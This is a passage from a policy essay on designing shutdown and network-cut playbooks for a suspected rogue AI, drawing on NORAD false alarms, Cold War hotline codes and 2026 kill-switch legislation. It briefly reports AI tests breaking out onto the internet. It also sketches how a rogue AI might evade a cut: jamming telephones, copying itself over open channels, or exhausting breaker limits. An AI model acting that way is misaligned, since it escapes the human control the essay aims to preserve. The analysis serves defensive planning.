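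Before taking those larger steps, officials need confirmation from a source that the original fault could not have affected. NORAD's radars were such a source. The central feed only appeared to be one for NYSE, because it was returning the exchange's own false quotes. For a rogue AI, useful sources might include a carrier's traffic counts, a building's electricity use or an inspector standing next to the machines. Barnett and colleagues list one such method, inferring what a data centre is computing from measurements taken outside it. They also suggest that watermarks and tools for detecting AI-written text might help locate a rogue system.

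Responders need to know which data centre to cut off as much as whether to cut one off. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues judged that there were no working prototypes of chips that could report their own location, but that inspectors could already visit data centres and count the chips. Keeping a register of large data centres would reduce the chance of cutting off the wrong one.

Confirmation takes time and misses some real events. In the earlier worked example, adding an independent check raised the share of missed events from 5 to 14.5 per cent. That increase is acceptable before cutting off a region, but too large before pausing one test.

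### Keep tests apart and announce them

Test data caused NORAD's alarm in November 1979, and the seven AI break-ins disclosed in the summer of 2026 all came from tests. NORAD responded by building a separate test centre. AI companies can similarly run dangerous tests on equipment with no route to the internet, though they would learn less about how a model behaves with internet access.

AI companies could also tell a confidential government desk when a hacking test starts and ends, and which network addresses it uses. If Hugging Face had been able to ask such a desk in July 2026, it might have found the source of the attack within hours. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, when they agreed to give notice of planned missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction, according to a summary by PNND, a network of legislators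 who support nuclear disarmament.

People might use the register to dismiss real alarms, much as OpenAI's staff dismissed the June alert once they had traced it to a test. Officials should therefore use the register to find out whom to telephone, but they should not clear the alarm until somebody has confirmed that the test is still contained. They would also have to protect the register, because an attacker who could read it would know when an attack might pass for a test.

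### Set a deadline and an expiry date

A playbook should settle in advance what happens if time runs out before an alarm can be checked, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule now does for severe alerts. But a stated default helps anyone who can delay the check. A forger can exploit a default to disconnect just by keeping officials from reaching the person who could expose the forgery, and a rogue AI can exploit a default to stay connected by jamming the telephones.

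Network cuts should also end automatically unless somebody renews them, like a trading pause and unlike Italy's blocks. A cut could lapse after, say, six hours unless a named official extended it and recorded why. In a real incident, however, the AI could get its connection back because an official missed a deadline.

Staged reconnection would reduce that risk. Gruetzemacher recommends that computers return in a "safe mode" that allows little except diagnosis, and suggests building one specifically for AI data centres. Officials could then restore hospitals and payment systems first and leave suspect machines isolated. Gruetzemacher thinks replacing all of a country's network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential.

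### Protect the telephones and rehearse the restart

Anyone planning a deliberate cut should set aside separate channels for emergency calls and for repair crews, since the Rogers outage disrupted both. The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a useful model. *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a memo by the US Department of Defense (1977), describes one teletype circuit through London, another through Rome, and two satellite circuits that were nearly ready. Staff at the two ends worked together hourly, so they would probably have noticed a fault before they needed the line in a crisis.

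The AI might use any channel that stays open. Limiting these channels to voice and short text would make it harder for the AI to copy itself through them, since AI models are very large files. It could still send instructions to its copies that way, so somebody would have to watch the channels.

Restarting needs practice too, and Facebook's drills helped it recover in 2021. A country could disconnect one region's government offices for an hour on a Sunday morning and see which systems fail to come back. Such drills would cause some failures, and a drill could also get into live systems, as NORAD's simulation did. Most regions would never take part in a full rehearsal, so the first real restart would still cause unexpected problems.

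### Publish the mistakes

Outsiders know how often NORAD raised false alarms because of a Senate investigation. On 20 June 1980, two weeks after the second chip failure, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee told Hart and Goldwater to investigate, and they had an unclassified version of their report printed. A playbook could make such reporting routine by requiring a yearly count of alarms, cuts and mistaken cuts, with the cause and length of each. After some years, officials would have at least a rough error rate to use in the threshold calculation.

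A detailed account could teach an AI or a hostile state how to set off an alarm. Publishing the counts promptly and the technical details later would reduce this risk. Getting officials to admit that some cuts were mistakes would be harder. If they count every cut not followed by an attack as a success, the published error rate will be zero and nobody will learn from it.

### Which way should a broken breaker fail?

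Gruetzemacher's rule that a compromised breaker should disconnect conflicts with the demand for verification with extremely high confidence before the largest cuts. Under that rule, if somebody tampers with a breaker that controls a power grid, the power goes off even though nobody has verified anything.

Gruetzemacher mostly avoids this conflict by not using automatic breakers for the largest cuts, but reintroduces it in a footnote. The footnote's suggestion is that there may have to be protocols that default to the largest measures without further orders if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure controls.

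Lost contact is weak evidence of a rogue AI, because a storm or a software fault can also cause it, and so would the playbook's own network cuts. Suppose officials wrongly disconnect a country's networks and can no longer reach the power companies. If the rule is to shut down the grid when contact is lost, the power companies would then do so, and one false alarm would have caused the playbook's most damaging step. Facebook's DNS sites made its 2021 outage worse by following a similar rule.

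The right default depends on how much a wrong cut would damage:

| Step | If time runs out before anyone can check | If the breaker itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one test or training run | Stop it | Stop it |
| Isolate one data centre | Isolate it for a few hours, unless emergency services depend on it | Isolate it, with a limit on how many can go at once |
| Cut off a cloud region or part of a national network | Stay connected, but keep the smaller cuts in place | Stay connected and alert the officials on duty |
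| Shut down the power grid or the global internet | Leave it on | Leave it on |

If a country had 500 data centres, each with a breaker that wrongly disconnected it for an hour once every 20 years, it would have about 25 one-hour outages a year, each limited to one data centre. These would be a nuisance, but most operators could plan for them. If one equally reliable breaker controlled the whole national network, the country would lose its internet for an hour about once every 20 years.

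That calculation assumes the 500 breakers fail independently. If they all run the same software, a bad update could disconnect every data centre in the country at once, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers. Limiting how many breakers can disconnect automatically would prevent this, because the rest would stay connected until a person decided whether to disconnect them. An AI that compromised enough breakers could use up the limit to keep the rest connected, but doing so would also set off a very visible alarm.

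The default for a cloud region is the hardest to set. If the region stays connected when time runs out, a fast AI will sometimes escape. But officials would already have isolated the suspect data centres by then, and too many hospitals and payment systems depend on a region to disconnect it merely because nobody could be reached. The default could change in a country that had prepared those services to run without the cloud.

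### When a cut crosses a border

Cutting off a country also affects its neighbours, which lose access to the services they use there. They may not know why, and a sudden loss of routes can look like the start of an attack. Even an order to one company can have effects abroad. In a Commons debate in June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, cited the American order on Fable 5 when she warned that a foreign decision could disrupt British public services.

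False alarms can also spread. If ten countries each make a cut because of a false alarm once in 20 years, and each also cuts whenever another does, all ten will be cut off about once every two years. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to ask for the evidence behind another country's cut instead of treating the cut itself as evidence. They should also check where that evidence came from, because two governments that rely on the same company's alert don't have independent evidence.

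The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. According to the Stanley Center (2020), an American working paper of December 1962 that led to the hotline warned that one side could mistake an accident for a deliberate act. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of certain incidents. In September 1976 they added a protocol, attached to the US Department of Defense memo, that reduced six such notices to a code word and a number. Each side kept the full text of every message, so the sender did not have to draft anything during a crisis.

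The last column suggests what a similar agreement on rogue AI might contain.

| Code | What it meant in the 1976 protocol | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accident or unauthorised act may have detonated a nuclear weapon | An AI may have escaped our control |
| ATOM 222 | Our missile warning system has detected unidentified objects | We have detected AI agents we cannot identify |
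| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with our warning system or its communications | Something is interfering with our monitoring |
| ATOM 444 | Our unarmed missile has gone off course | One of our tests has reached the internet |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident and ask you to clarify | Your networks have gone offline, and we ask you to explain |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we do not want you to misread our actions | We are cutting our own networks, and this is not an attack |

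A country that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to send any relevant information urgently. This duty is probably the most useful part to copy. With a similar duty in place, an American official who saw unknown agents could ask whether they came from a Chinese laboratory, and China would already have agreed to check and reply.

According to the US Department of Defense, a hotline message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, while translating an incoming one took about ten minutes. The codes were meant to save some of that time.

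It is hard to know how well the protocol worked. It took effect in March 1977, but according to the National Security Archive, it may have been entirely secret until 2013. It was in force during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and code 222 might seem to fit them. Brezhnev still wrote to complain five days after the November 1979 alarm, so any reassurance he had received by then had not satisfied him.

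An AI agreement would be harder to run than the protocol, which had only two members, each of which knew where its own missiles were. France reached a separate understanding with the Soviet Union by exchanging letters in July 1976 (*Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1977), but a network cut could affect nearly every country. A government might also lie about an AI its own military had released, or sincerely deny one it had not noticed. The messages would need a channel that survives the cut and that an AI cannot imitate. Even so, preparing six short messages would take very little work, and governments could start with the few countries that host most of the large data centres.

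### The American bill and the British amendment

Two proposals from 2026 would let a government order an AI shutdown. Both show how legislators handle the chance of error, though neither would grant a general power to cut networks.

The sponsors of Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, according to US House of Representatives records. The details here come from the draft dated 13 July that Lieu published (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

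The British proposal began as an amendment to a cyber security bill by Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. Its text is in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The bill went to the House of Lords in June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised version of the amendment there, which is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

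| | US bill, July draft | UK amendment, Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| What officials could shut down | Large AI companies' systems | Data centres, and AI systems in wide use |
| Standard of proof | The homeland security secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | The minister has "reasonable grounds to believe" there is an emergency |
| Proportionality | The order must fit the nature and immediacy of the incident | No explicit requirement |
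| Appeal | Reconsideration by the same secretary, then a federal court | High Court, but only against enforcement action |
| Compensation | None mentioned | The High Court may order it, with the same limit |
| Expiry date | None | None |
| Report to legislators | Yes, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |

The American bill requires the secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but it sets no standard for how likely an incident must be to justify an order. Its definition of an incident is also very broad. It covers an AI whose unintended conduct kills ten people, but also one that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, which could describe a fairly ordinary malfunction. The proportionality rule is therefore almost the only safeguard against excessive orders.

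Another part of the bill would help with that by directing the secretary to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down or switching to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But these considerations apply when the secretary writes rules about what companies must be able to do, and they are not conditions for an emergency order.

Under the bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. That is the wrong default for an order that may be mistaken, because officials could leave the shutdown in place by doing nothing. A company could also go to court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day, but there is no penalty for shutting down too much. Anthropic faced a similar imbalance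 in June 2026 and cut off everyone.

The bill might also miss real events, because an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion covers a test that escapes, as OpenAI's did. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and an AI that doubled daily could multiply more than 30,000-fold in that time if it found enough machines. An order to a developer also couldn't stop copies running on stolen computers. The bill does require companies to preserve the model and its records after an order, which would help investigators find out whether the alarm was false.

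The British amendment's standard is clearer, but it combines two vague thresholds. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an AI has helped to compromise important networks, and that this carries a "reasonable likelihood" of contributing to a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that each threshold meant a one in three chance. The minister could then act on a one in nine chance of catastrophe. That may be enough to justify closing one data centre, but the amendment applies the same standard to closing all of them.

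It also lacks steps short of a shutdown. The main power is to direct a shutdown of AI systems, including those that essential services use. A minister who used it in response to a false alarm could disable a hospital's software, with no explicit duty to weigh that harm first.

The amendment provides for preparation better than the American bill does, because it would require regular exercises and secure channels between ministers and operators. But the exercises would test whether operators can receive and carry out a shutdown order, not whether they can restart. Operators would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before they could resume. After a false alarm, there would be no incident to report or recurrence to prevent, but the amendment provides no quicker way to resume.

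The right to seek relief or compensation in the High Court applies when officials close premises or turn off systems because they suspect an operator of breaking the rules. It does not clearly cover an operator that obeys a mistaken direction, though ordinary judicial review would presumably still be available. An operator that obeys should have at least as good a claim as one suspected of breaking the rules. The Lords version also seems to contain a numbering error, because the clause on the right to relief now refers to the subsection on criminal penalties.

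A separate amendment by Clement-Jones would require yearly counts of cyber incidents. Adding false alarms and mistaken shutdowns to those counts would be a small change.

Clement-Jones called the shutdown power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected it in September, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model was still available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That argument is good for models hosted abroad but weaker for an AI running in a British data centre. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London was Europe's largest data-centre market.

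In October the government proposed its own amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Better information about incidents could reduce false alarms, but it would not settle how to respond to them.

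### Would planning for mistakes make officials hesitate?

This attention to false alarms might make officials too cautious. An official who knows that a cut may lead to a parliamentary debate, a compensation claim and an entry in a published list of errors has reasons to wait. If the AI is real, waiting could be a worse mistake than acting on a false alarm.

But, as Gruetzemacher argues, leaders are more willing to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. The threat of a shutdown might even deter an AI, though only one that weighs its chances before acting and believes the threat.

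The cases give the argument some support. In June 1980, SAC's duty controller sent crews to their bombers in under two minutes, an almost harmless step. In July 2026, Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it began to suspect a problem. But OpenAI's staff let their test run in June, when they could also have stopped it with little disruption. People find it easier to act when a mistake would be survivable, but only if they think there is something to act on. There is no evidence either way about the largest cuts, because nobody has ever ordered one.

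Making cuts less harmful would also make them more common. If a government halved the damage from each mistaken cut but made twice as many, false alarms would do as much total damage as before. That could still be worthwhile if cutting more often also stopped more real events.

Most of these precautions take no time during an emergency. Companies can register tests, protect telephone lines and rehearse a restart beforehand, and officials can count their errors afterwards. The exceptions are confirmation and high-level approval, which slow a decision down. A government worried about hesitation could drop both for the smallest cuts, where an unnecessary stop does little harm, and keep them for cuts that would disconnect a hospital.
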